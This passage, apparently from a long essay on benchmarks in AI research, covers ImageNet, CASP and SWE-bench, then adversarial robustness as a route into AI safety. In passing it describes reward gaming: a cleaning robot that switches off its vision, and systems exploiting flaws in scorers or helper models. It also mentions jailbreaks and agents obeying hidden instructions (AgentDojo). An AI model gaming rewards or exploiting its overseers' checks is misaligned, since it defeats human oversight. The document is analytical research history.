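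Liberman offers more direct evidence, saying that taking part became so valuable that many research groups joined without funding. He doesn't say how many, and he may be biased in favor of such datasets because he works for a consortium that distributes them. Still, unfunded groups are better evidence of a benchmark's appeal than groups that came for a grant. The regular meetings, where teams had to explain their work to each other, may have mattered as much as the data.

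The newcomers eventually crowded out other approaches. In 1993 Kenneth Church and colleagues started a small workshop for people who wanted to learn about language from large collections of text. Few papers in the field included an evaluation section at the time, but nearly all did ten years later. Church wrote that they had only wanted to make room for their own kind of work, but "now there is no longer much room for anything else".

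### Building ImageNet

When Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, arrived at Princeton in January 2007, she thought that a computer, like a child, would have to see many examples of a thing before it could recognise one at a glance. Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, recounts how Li found a plan for her dataset in the work of Christiane Fellbaum, the linguist in the next office. Fellbaum had spent 20 years on WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and Li decided to collect about a thousand pictures for each of its noun categories. Few colleagues saw the point. Olga Russakovsky, who later joined the project as a graduate student, explained that "prestige comes from building models".

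Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the team gathered the pictures.

1. They searched the web for every synonym of a category. Because search engines return only a limited number of results, they also added words from the definition ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.
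2. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each picture really showed the object.
3. At least ten people voted on each picture in a first sample from every category. From their disagreements the team calculated how many votes the remaining pictures needed. A Burmese cat might need five people, while an ordinary cat needed far fewer.

The team checked 1,500 of the pictures they later used for testing and found five mistakes. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories. Koch and Peterson note that the workers earned less than the minimum wage, which researchers have since said they regret.

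In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues hoped the dataset would offer "unparalleled opportunities" to computer vision and beyond. The reception was quiet. According to the journalist Dave Gershgorn, quoted in Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet*, a leading computer vision conference gave the team a poster instead of a talk, and they handed out ImageNet pens to attract interest.

### The contest

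In 2010 Li's team started a yearly contest to encourage colleagues to use ImageNet. The main task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Competitors received about 1.2 million training pictures, and from 2011 they had to label 100,000 test pictures whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. The contest was hard partly because some categories were very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog included from 2012.

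Each picture had only one official label, which could be unfair. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program would have no way of knowing which one to name. The organisers therefore let programs make five guesses. If a program answers "apple, bowl, strawberry, lemon, table", it is right. If it answers "apple, bowl, fig, lemon, table", it is wrong. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five guesses are wrong:

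error = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

where *N* is the number of pictures and *d*ᵢⱼ is 0 if guess *j* matches the label of picture *i* and 1 if it doesn't. Someone who guessed at random would have a top-5 error of 99.5 per cent.

| Year | Winner of the classification task | Top-5 error | Teams in the whole contest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | 11 |
| 2011 | Xerox and a partner | 25.8% | 4 |
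| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | 6 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 24 |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 36 |

The Toronto team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won in 2012 with a neural network that became known as AlexNet. It got nearly 10,000 more test pictures right than the runner-up, which had an error of 26.2 per cent. (The often-quoted AlexNet error of about 15 per cent, or 15.3 before rounding, comes from versions that the team also trained on extra ImageNet pictures.) Progress with the older methods seems to have stalled, since the runner-up did no better than the 2011 winner, although the organisers had changed some of the categories in between.

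The ImageNet competition drew few teams at first. The number fell from 11 to 4 and recovered only to 6 in 2012, then rose to 24 in 2013. The organisers had added a new task in 2013, but 18 of the 24 teams entered the original one, three times as many as in 2012. Most of the newcomers used neural networks. One team, made up of a self-employed person and a high school student, misclassified 82 per cent of the images. The competition had been equally open to newcomers for three years, so AlexNet's success probably explains the increase better than the benchmark's existence.

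The winner's error fell to 3.57 per cent in 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017, and the organisers then retired the classification contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error at about 5 per cent.

### Why researchers changed methods

Earlier winners computed features that people had designed, such as patterns of edges in small patches of a picture, and then trained a simpler program to classify pictures by those features. AlexNet started from the colours of the pixels and learned its own features. During training, such a network predicts a label for a picture, and an algorithm calculates how much each of the network's adjustable numbers contributed to the error. The algorithm then shifts each number slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats for the other pictures.

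Koch and Peterson say that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, except that AlexNet had eight hidden layers instead of three and 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Researchers had largely abandoned neural networks by the early 2000s because they were slow and awkward to train.

Graphics chips solved much of that problem. Training a network takes a huge number of simple calculations, and these chips, designed for video games, can do many of them at once. A few years before AlexNet, Andrew Ng and his students had shown that the chips greatly speed up training. Without them, training a network of AlexNet's size would have been impractical even with a good dataset.

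ImageNet supplied the large number of labelled pictures that a large network needs. It also provided a comparison that was hard to dismiss, because the Toronto team's rivals had the same training data and took the same test. AlexNet was not the first network to run on graphics chips, but no earlier network had beaten other methods so clearly in such a prominent contest. Neural networks were also improving on other vision datasets and on language tasks, so researchers would probably have adopted them without ImageNet, perhaps a few years later.

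Most industry money came after AlexNet's win. Google had founded its Brain lab in 2011, but Facebook hired LeCun to start its own lab in 2013, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. This money cannot explain why AlexNet won, but it helps explain why the field stayed with neural networks, because companies such as Google and Facebook already had the data and computers that ever-larger networks require. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion.

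Benchmarks had earlier helped to push neural networks aside. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that another method, the support vector machine, appeared stronger on the tests of the late 1990s. Researchers who switched to it were making a reasonable choice. But a benchmark can only compare methods on existing chips and data, so it can't show which method would improve most with more of both.

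### A different change from the one planned

Li wanted computers to recognise objects, and within a decade they could do so on her test. She was also right that data mattered. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) credit much of the progress to "north stars", critical problems that bring a discipline's efforts together.

However, the larger change was in method, and nobody had planned it. The organisers' test of object recognition was open to any technique, and the first two winners did not use neural networks. ImageNet made neural networks popular, and after 2012 they spread far beyond images. Researchers found that a network could learn a great deal by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which needs no human labels, so neural networks came to depend much less on datasets like ImageNet.

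Other researchers did imitate the dataset itself. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) lists an ImageNet of music and an ImageNet of medical images, among others. It also lists contestants who later founded companies.

This makes ImageNet an awkward precedent for the bridge strategy. It attracted people and had a lasting effect on what AI researchers publish and get funding for, but the direction of that change depended on which method scored best. Someone who builds a benchmark to draw people towards a target question cannot control what the winning method will lead them to work on.

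### The monoculture argument

Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", meaning a field with one approach (ever-larger neural networks) and one measure of merit (accuracy). They searched papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms belonging to five approaches, and estimated how fast researchers published on each. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. Output on the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

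They add that researchers stopped reporting some results they used to value. Papers once commonly included a curve showing how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, which helped methods that learned from little data stand out. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these curves.

Studies of dataset use support the same conclusion. Hardt reports that more than 15,000 papers include results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Koch and Peterson cite earlier work by Koch and others, which found that companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks the field uses. A few institutions can therefore influence what everyone else works on.

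Lotfi and colleagues think this also narrows who takes part. Neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and physicists helped found NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, but their role in it is now largely marginal, and competing for top scores often takes expensive computers. This complicates the claim that benchmarks bring in talent. Benchmarks may have opened the field to people without connections in the 1980s, but after 2012 they may have made it harder to enter for people without computing power.

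Whether benchmarks caused the monoculture is less clear. By Koch and Peterson's own account, the field used benchmarks for about 25 years while several families of methods flourished. It began to narrow when one method proved to improve reliably with more data and chips, both of which companies could supply. Benchmarks made that advantage visible and rewarded people for pursuing it, but the field might have converged on such an effective method without them.

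LeCun has defended the emphasis on results. When Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht accepted a prize at NeurIPS in 2017, they compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers could not explain why it worked. LeCun replied that avoiding better-performing methods because no theory yet explains them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Critics of benchmarks could use the same image, and Recht has since described machine learning as a search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't", in a passage that Lotfi and colleagues quote.

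### A fresh test of ImageNet

Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but thinks critics have overlooked a puzzle. Statisticians advise keeping a test set locked away, because people who use it repeatedly will start to fit their programs to its quirks. Machine-learning researchers instead put popular test sets online and used them constantly for years, which by that reasoning should have made the scores meaningless.

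To check whether this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 pictures for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Then they ran dozens of existing programs on the new set, from AlexNet and older methods to the best of 2018.

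Every program did worse on the new pictures. The best program's first guess was correct 72 per cent of the time, down from 83 per cent on the old test. The drop was too large to be chance, since a sample of 10,000 pictures is accurate to within about one percentage point. Either researchers had fitted their programs to the old test, or the new pictures were slightly harder.

If researchers had been fitting their programs to the old test, the later programs should have lost the most, because their designers had had more years to learn its quirks. The results showed the opposite. New accuracy followed old accuracy closely:

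new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

A program that scored 60 per cent on the old test would be expected to score 46.4 on the new one, and a program that scored 80 would be expected to score 68.6, so the gap between them would widen from 20 points to 22.2. The ranking of the programs tested hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their new pictures, the scores also returned almost exactly to their old levels, which supports the second explanation.

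The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a more drastic test. Researchers there built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size and number of categories but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They selected the images using only their captions, with no human checking. The well-known networks, when trained on ImageNot from scratch, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

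Hardt concludes that a benchmark's rankings are trustworthy even when its scores are not. This is a strong argument against the view that a decade of ImageNet progress was an illusion. The unreliable scores also undermine claims that computers had overtaken people at recognising objects, because slightly harder pictures cancelled about five years of progress. Koch and Peterson accept that accuracy improved but object to what researchers gave up for it, which Hardt's conclusion doesn't address.

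### Protein structures

Structural biologists also used a benchmark, in a contest called CASP. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment is slow. Every two years, CASP teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and these shapes serve as the hidden test set.

Speech researchers before 1987 could not agree on what counted as progress, so DARPA had to settle that with a benchmark. Biologists, by contrast, already agreed that they wanted protein structures and on how to check them, and CASP gave outsiders a way to help. DeepMind entered CASP twice, and its program AlphaFold effectively solved the task on the second attempt. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, whom Koch and Peterson quote, thought the problem suited DeepMind because it had clear objectives and metrics, and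 added that "science is almost never this way". The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for this work and for David Baker's protein design.

CASP is therefore a good example of a contest bringing new people to an existing question, though not to every question biologists had. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it. Koch and Peterson say biologists must now decide whether to keep studying how folding happens or build on the predictions instead. If they drop the harder question, the benchmark will have replaced it with one that could be scored, though many biologists wanted the structures more than the explanation.

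In 2017 Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran a similar contest in sociology, using data about disadvantaged families. It went much less well because the data were too sparse for the machine-learning programs of the time. A clear score attracts people with the right skills, but they also need data with enough information to solve the problem.

### When a score loses its meaning

ImageNet's rankings held up partly because everyone trained on the same pictures. Today's language models learn from huge collections of internet text, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a test a model has already seen. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed and a better one has not. He proposes training every model on the same practice material just before the test. This is much more work than running the test, and it needs cooperation from companies that keep their models private.

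Combining many tests into one ranking creates another problem, because adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. Hardt likens the ranking to an election in which each test is a voter. Under some voting rules, a minor candidate can change who wins.

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, shows how far a benchmark's scores can drift from the skill they are meant to measure. It consists of 500 problems from real software, and automatic tests check whether a model has solved each one. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had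 seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the set, are faulty. They did little harm while models were failing most of the sound problems. Once models could solve most of the sound ones, much of the remaining difference between models depended on which could guess what a faulty test required or recall the answer. A company could then raise its score without making its model better at programming. OpenAI sells coding models and had its own reasons to prefer other tests, but Epoch's later rating makes the criticism more credible.

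Researchers usually respond to a benchmark that is no longer useful by building another. Lotfi and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for AI safety. Whether a photograph shows a strawberry doesn't depend on who scores the test, but people have to decide what counts as an aligned or safe system before anyone can score one. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that higher scores on alignment or safety correspond to real progress, as higher scores did in object recognition. Robustness benchmarks largely avoid this difficulty, because people can still recognize a dog in an altered photograph.

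## Adversarial examples as a route into AI safety

Researchers can score a defence against adversarial examples without first agreeing on what makes an AI system safe. This appealed to people who wanted to draw machine-learning researchers into alignment. From about 2016 they presented robustness as a safety problem, and Open Philanthropy paid for research on it. The subject grew enormously, but most of the growth had other causes. There is little sign that many of the researchers moved on to alignment.

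### How robustness became a safety problem

Security researchers were already studying how to get spam past machine-learning filters in 2004. The subject became famous after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that tiny changes to a photograph could make a neural network misclassify it.

None of this work began as recruitment for AI safety. The model for such recruitment was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three others, most of them at Google or OpenAI. They described five ways in which a learning system might cause an accident. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision. For each problem, they suggested experiments that researchers could run on existing systems.

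Adversarial examples were not among the five problems. The closest was distributional shift, which is about how a system copes with situations unlike those in its training. But in February 2017 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at OpenAI described adversarial examples as a concrete problem in AI safety that researchers could address in the short term.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons most fully when it recommended a $100,000 gift to Stanford for work by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy considered Tramèr a very strong student and expected excellent work on machine-learning security to be very important for AI safety. It also expected more money in such areas to move the field in a direction it liked, and called the gift "a small nudge in that direction". For most later robustness grants, it gave only the one-line reason it had given for Madry's.

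In 2021 Hendrycks wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and with Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*. They argued from engineering disasters, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people and the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value. Readers could accept this argument without having any opinion about superintelligent machines.

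### The case for robustness

Supporters pointed out that robustness researchers can write down exactly what they want. Madry and colleagues put it this way:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], with no pixel changed by more than *ε*

Here *L* is again the network's error. The designer chooses the network's adjustable numbers, *θ*, to keep *L* small on average even under the attacker's most harmful change, *δ*. A common rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether such a defence worked.

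Researchers also had reasons to work on adversarial examples that had nothing to do with alignment. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences by Carlini, Goodfellow, Madry and six others, lists several, including protection against real attackers. Another is that people and machines differ widely in robustness. An attacker can reduce a program with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not.

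The argument for a shared mechanism is more ambitious. Hendrycks imagines one AI system that has learned to score how good an outcome is for people, and another that searches for actions with high scores. Suppose the scorer badly overrates one plan in a million. Someone who checks a thousand ordinary plans will probably never notice, but a system that compares ten million will find about ten overrated ones and tend to choose one because their scores are so high. If the scorer were robust, the searching system could raise its score only by finding better plans. Hendrycks wanted researchers to practise on images because attacks on image classifiers are especially strong, which makes them a good stand-in for a powerful optimiser.

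In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the safety research non-profit FAR.AI applied the same reasoning to actual alignment proposals. Most proposals use helper systems to train or check the main system. When a helper's judgements serve as the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting the helper's mistakes. FAR.AI rated this risk as high for learning from human feedback and lower for imitating people.

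FAR.AI also had evidence against the hope that systems would become robust simply by becoming more capable. Its researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go-playing system. Their program beat a superhuman version of KataGo 97 per cent of the time, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power that went into KataGo. FAR.AI put the chance of anyone solving robustness before AI transforms society at 20 per cent, and the chance that nobody ever will at 35 per cent, though it said these were guesses.

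Longtime alignment researchers disagreed about how much the image problem could teach them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Yudkowsky expected any network trained in the usual way to keep hidden errors that a powerful intelligence could find. He did not expect Goodfellow to solve this in time, but would have recommended giving him $1 billion if Goodfellow said he could use it productively. Christiano thought larger networks, trained on enough adversarial examples, would probably become robust.

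A later experiment supports Christiano somewhat. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained image networks to resist small changes, then looked for larger changes that still caused errors. These changes also altered what people thought they saw, so the trained networks classified images more as people do. But a commenter on the post pointed out that this kind of training requires a limit on what the attacker may do and correct answers for everything within that limit. Images can meet both requirements, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Nobody has a comparable rule for plans that a superintelligent system might invent, so the two problems may need different solutions even if they share a mechanism.

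Supporters also hoped that robustness research would make AI safety respectable. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a 2018 personal blog post, responds to a newspaper article in which Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. The post argues that machine-learning researchers would scoff at philosophers who told them their science was dangerous, and that safety researchers should work on problems they could test now. It lists *Concrete Problems* first among work that had begun to bridge the gap. Hendrycks also considered robustness useful for building a safety community and improving its culture.

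### Who came

The best record of researchers entering the field is a list Carlini kept of every paper on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018) put the list at more than 1,000 papers, on a page he last updated in November 2019. It had 13,697 when he stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Even allowing for researchers who wrote many papers, a large number must have worked on the problem.

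The recruiters can claim credit for only a small part of this. Open Philanthropy made the first of its two grants to Cihang Xie at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in January 2021, more than a year after the list had passed 1,000 papers. Researchers had a puzzling result, a clear score and a plausible security threat, and would probably have entered the field without encouragement from people worried about alignment. Robustness therefore passes the test of entry, but because the problem itself attracted researchers, much as oncogene research did.

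### What eight grant recipients did next

No study has followed robustness researchers through their careers. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence the field through the researchers whose robustness work it funded, so looking at them is a small substitute for such a study. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that funded much of its grant-making, published the grant amounts.

| Recipient | Where, at the time | Amount | Afterwards |
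| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Led OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks from 2023, then moved to other work there in 2024 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | University of Washington | $730,000 | Stanford and Anthropic; also helped build large open training datasets |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000, then $114,000 | Still at Santa Cruz at the second grant, in 2023 |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | OpenAI |
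| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Still at Berkeley; defends language models against hidden instructions |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Still there; joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee |
| Florian Tramèr | Stanford | $100,000, with Boneh | ETH Zurich; studies the security of language models |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Carnegie Mellon |

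These awards total about $3.7 million. Retention looks good, since at least Kolter, Tramèr and Wagner kept working on attacks and defences and applied their skills to language models.

Carry-over is harder to judge. Madry's team at OpenAI worked on the dangers that worried the recruiters, but it measured what models could do rather than whether they had the right aims, and he led it for less than a year. Kolter gained a say over a leading AI company's safety decisions, which recruiters would welcome, but as an overseer. Tramèr and Schmidt wrote a paper with Carlini and others on whether models trained to be helpful and harmless stay that way under attack, which is about halfway between the two questions. If carry-over means making alignment one's main subject, probably no more than one or two of the eight qualify.

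Carlini was not in this group, but he has made a similar move. He worked at Google when he helped write *Unsolved Problems* and has since joined Anthropic. In his talk to alignment researchers, he introduced himself as a computer security person who was probably among the people in the room who knew least about alignment.

These careers do not show that robustness work led anyone towards safety. Open Philanthropy chose people it already thought talented and relevant, so they may already have been moving towards safety. AI companies also hired large numbers of machine-learning researchers after 2022, whatever they had worked on before. A fair test would need a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a grant, or equally successful vision researchers who never worked on robustness. We can also infer little from eight funded researchers about the people who wrote nearly 14,000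 papers.

In his 2022 review of open problems, Hendrycks reported that numerous researchers were working on adversarial robustness, while only a handful were trying to keep AI systems from seeking power or to make them act ethically. He found nobody working on getting AI to help with moral philosophy. If many robustness researchers had been moving on to other safety problems, these would not have had so few people working on them nine years after adversarial examples were discovered.

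### Safety papers before and after ChatGPT

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* has the latest figures on what machine-learning researchers publish. The figures come from using a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main conferences since 2019.

| Conference year | Share about safety | Papers about safety | All papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
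| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

This looks like agenda change, but recruitment through robustness research explains it poorly. More than 90 per cent of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and research takes about a year to reach a conference. Robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, but those years had only 105 safety papers in total. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, overtook it in 2023, just before the steepest rise in safety papers.

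The growth also came mainly from outside the safety field's institutions. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose links could be checked had one. Language models gave outsiders a reason to join, since companies needed chatbots that refuse dangerous requests and academics could experiment on the same models the public used. Some of the rise may be relabelling, as in nanotechnology, because a paper on training a chatbot to behave well can now count as alignment.

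Robustness researchers may still have made later safety work easier. Robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and safeguards together account for 783 of the 2,328 safety papers, or about a third. People who had spent years breaking image classifiers had useful skills when language models arrived, and conference reviewers were used to papers about attacking models. But the research group that led the most safety papers was MATS, a fellowship programme in which newcomers work directly on safety under a mentor. Such mentoring is one of the ordinary ways to build a field and doesn't require an entry problem.

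*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical safety organisations had the equivalent of about 300 full-time researchers in 2022 and 600 in September 2025. Safety papers increased fifteenfold while the number of researchers doubled, which is consistent with most of the papers coming from outside these organisations. Commenters pointed out that the estimate excludes academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, so the true number of researchers is probably higher. It is unclear whether the field has reached the thousands of researchers that Hendrycks wanted.

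How much safety research existed before ChatGPT depends heavily on what counts as safety. Georgetown University researchers also include ethics, governance and robustness in general, and found that such work grew from about 1,800 papers in 2017 to over 7,000 in 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). Most of this work was not about alignment.

AI companies seem to favour safety work close to their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found that 39 per cent of leading companies' safety papers were about learning from human feedback and 24 per cent about interpretability. OpenAI's safety staff also includes a robustness team, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

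### Objections from inside and outside

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who worked on robustness. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and three colleagues argued that the usual rules did not match real threats. Researchers limited the attacker to changes too small to see, but few real attackers care whether their changes are visible. *Unsolved Problems* gave the similar example of malicious software, which has to evade the detector but does not have to resemble a particular harmless program. It advised researchers not to focus too heavily on any one simplification.

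Defenders of the small-change problem reply that they always knew it was simplified. A network that fails when a few pixels change slightly will also fail against an attacker with more freedom, so passing this test is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. This is a good reason to have started with the problem, but a weaker one for the thousands of papers that followed, especially as so few produced a defence that lasted.

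| Defences re-examined | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Nine accepted at one conference in 2018 | Six failed completely and one partly |
| Thirteen from leading conferences, re-examined in 2020 | All thirteen failed |

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined in the second of these studies, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The designers of every defence had tried to test it against attacks tailored to it, which was by then the accepted standard. Breaking them all took the team two months, as Carlini recalls in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020). In his later talk he described another defence, from a top security conference, whose accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 5 per cent under attack. Even the best defences improved steadily only until about 2020, and then levelled off for four years on a standard set of small images.

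There was some progress. FAR.AI cites a 2022 method that guarantees the right answer on 77.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures under very small changes. With changes three times as large, which people still can't see, the figure falls to 54.6 per cent, below AlexNet's accuracy on unaltered pictures in 2012.

Few researchers moved from adversarial examples to alignment, but the field's failures still informed alignment research. Carlini warned alignment researchers not to choose a problem that includes adversarial examples as a special case, because they would then have to solve something his field had failed to solve in ten years. FAR.AI drew a related conclusion and became most interested in alignment methods that still work when some of the AI systems involved are vulnerable.

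Publication rewards are a more direct problem for the bridge strategy. Conferences accepted all thirteen of the defences that later failed, so their designers got full credit for work that did not hold up. A researcher who switched to alignment would have given up a reliable supply of papers. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had a related worry that companies would be full of people "concerned about safety" whose research had no bearing on it. In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, he compares them to environmentalists who study the roots of an obscure tree and tell themselves they are working on climate change.

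Critch was writing about general AI research, but the warning fits robustness well. Still, he advised young researchers to spend their early years learning whatever would help them understand safety, rather than going straight to the hardest questions. They should not claim that this work already contributed to safety, and they should deliberately change direction once they were ready. On that view, several years of robustness research could be a good apprenticeship, as long as the researcher then moves on.

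Finally, some of the work may have made AI more capable and so brought the danger closer. There is little evidence of this for images. Hendrycks notes that almost no robustness method improved ordinary accuracy and training on adversarial examples greatly reduced it. He was less sure about text, where examples that people wrote to trick a model seemed to improve it in general. The objection applies more strongly to other entry problems. The 2018 blog post's list of bridging work includes a 2017 method for training AI systems on human preferences, which companies later used to turn language models into popular products.

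### From photographs to language models

Many robustness researchers now study jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce material it was trained to refuse. This is closer to what the recruiters wanted, because it concerns general-purpose systems and the aims that their designers tried to give them. But it has lost much of what made the original problem attractive, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. (Carlini and Tramèr are the other two authors. The title is from the 2026 conference version.)

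| | Altered photographs | Jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a failure | The wrong label | A "harmful" answer, which nobody can define formally |
| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel slightly | Write anything, and in some studies retrain the model |
| Who finds the worst cases | A program | Often a person |
| Who marks the result | A computer, from a list of labels | Often another language model, which makes mistakes |
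| Whether others can repeat the test | Yes, on the same network | Often not, because companies change their models without notice |

A defence can also score perfectly by refusing every request, so researchers have to measure whether the model is still useful, and usefulness is equally hard to define. Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. They recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding pick narrow, formal sub-problems, as the image researchers did. They also recommend that papers state whether they aim at scientific understanding or at exposing a real danger.

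They also consider the opposite view, that the problems look harder because researchers have finally stopped studying toy problems. They accept that newer models, which are harder to attack than older ones, may be real progress in ordinary use, but reply that worst-case performance has barely improved and that poor tests make it hard to tell. Both views could be right. As the entry problem moved closer to the target question, researchers lost the clear measure of progress that had attracted them.

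### Newer ways to recruit

Later schemes are more explicit about their aims. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million for research grants. The project sets out alignment problems for specialists in other disciplines, including complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science.

Complexity theorists, for example, study what someone with limited time can check. A judge who can only check a single written solution can settle a certain class of problems. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, now the institute's chief scientist, and two colleagues showed that a judge who listens to two perfect debaters can in theory settle a class believed to be much larger. People might likewise supervise an AI system that knows more than they do by having it argue against a copy of itself. Real models are not perfect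 debaters, so theorists still have to find out what happens when one side can mislead the judge with little effort.

A theorist who takes up this question is working on alignment from the start, so the project doesn't depend on anyone moving into alignment later. The risk is that the mathematics drifts away from real AI systems, as Rashevsky's did from real cells.

Open Philanthropy took a similar approach in February 2025, when it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Adversarial machine learning was one of several groups of topics, and applicants could see how each related to the risks that worried the funder.

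The Center for AI Safety kept closer to the older strategy by offering $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. One of the top prizes in 2025 went to AgentDojo, which Tramèr and colleagues built to test whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Rando and colleagues note that AgentDojo measures success precisely, which is rare in this area, but relies on simulated tasks and is hard to extend. It is too early to say whether any of these schemes will keep its recruits in the field.

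Recruiters also have to consider how much of this research AI systems will do. If the systems can do a large share, a shortage of researchers matters less than it did in 2021. Work that can be scored automatically is the easiest to hand over, because a system can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that do well. Defences for image classifiers fit that description much better than alignment does. Carlini thought nobody knew how to check a defence for a language model as reliably as he could check one for images. If that remains true, AI systems could produce more safety research than anyone can assess, and the field would most need people who can tell which results to believe.

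## Studies of how scientists change topics

Economists have studied topic changes among many more scientists than the eight grant recipients whose careers followed robustness research. Most of these studies use publication records, which show only the moves that ended in a paper. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, used grant applications instead, so he could see researchers trying to change topics before the outcome was known.

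### The price of a small change

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) normally lets researchers propose their own topics. It also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for topics it wants studied, such as new technologies for studying the microbes in the human body. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined which scientists respond to these requests. His data covered about 140,000 potential applicants and 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a request. The scientist applied in about one of every 1,800 pairings.

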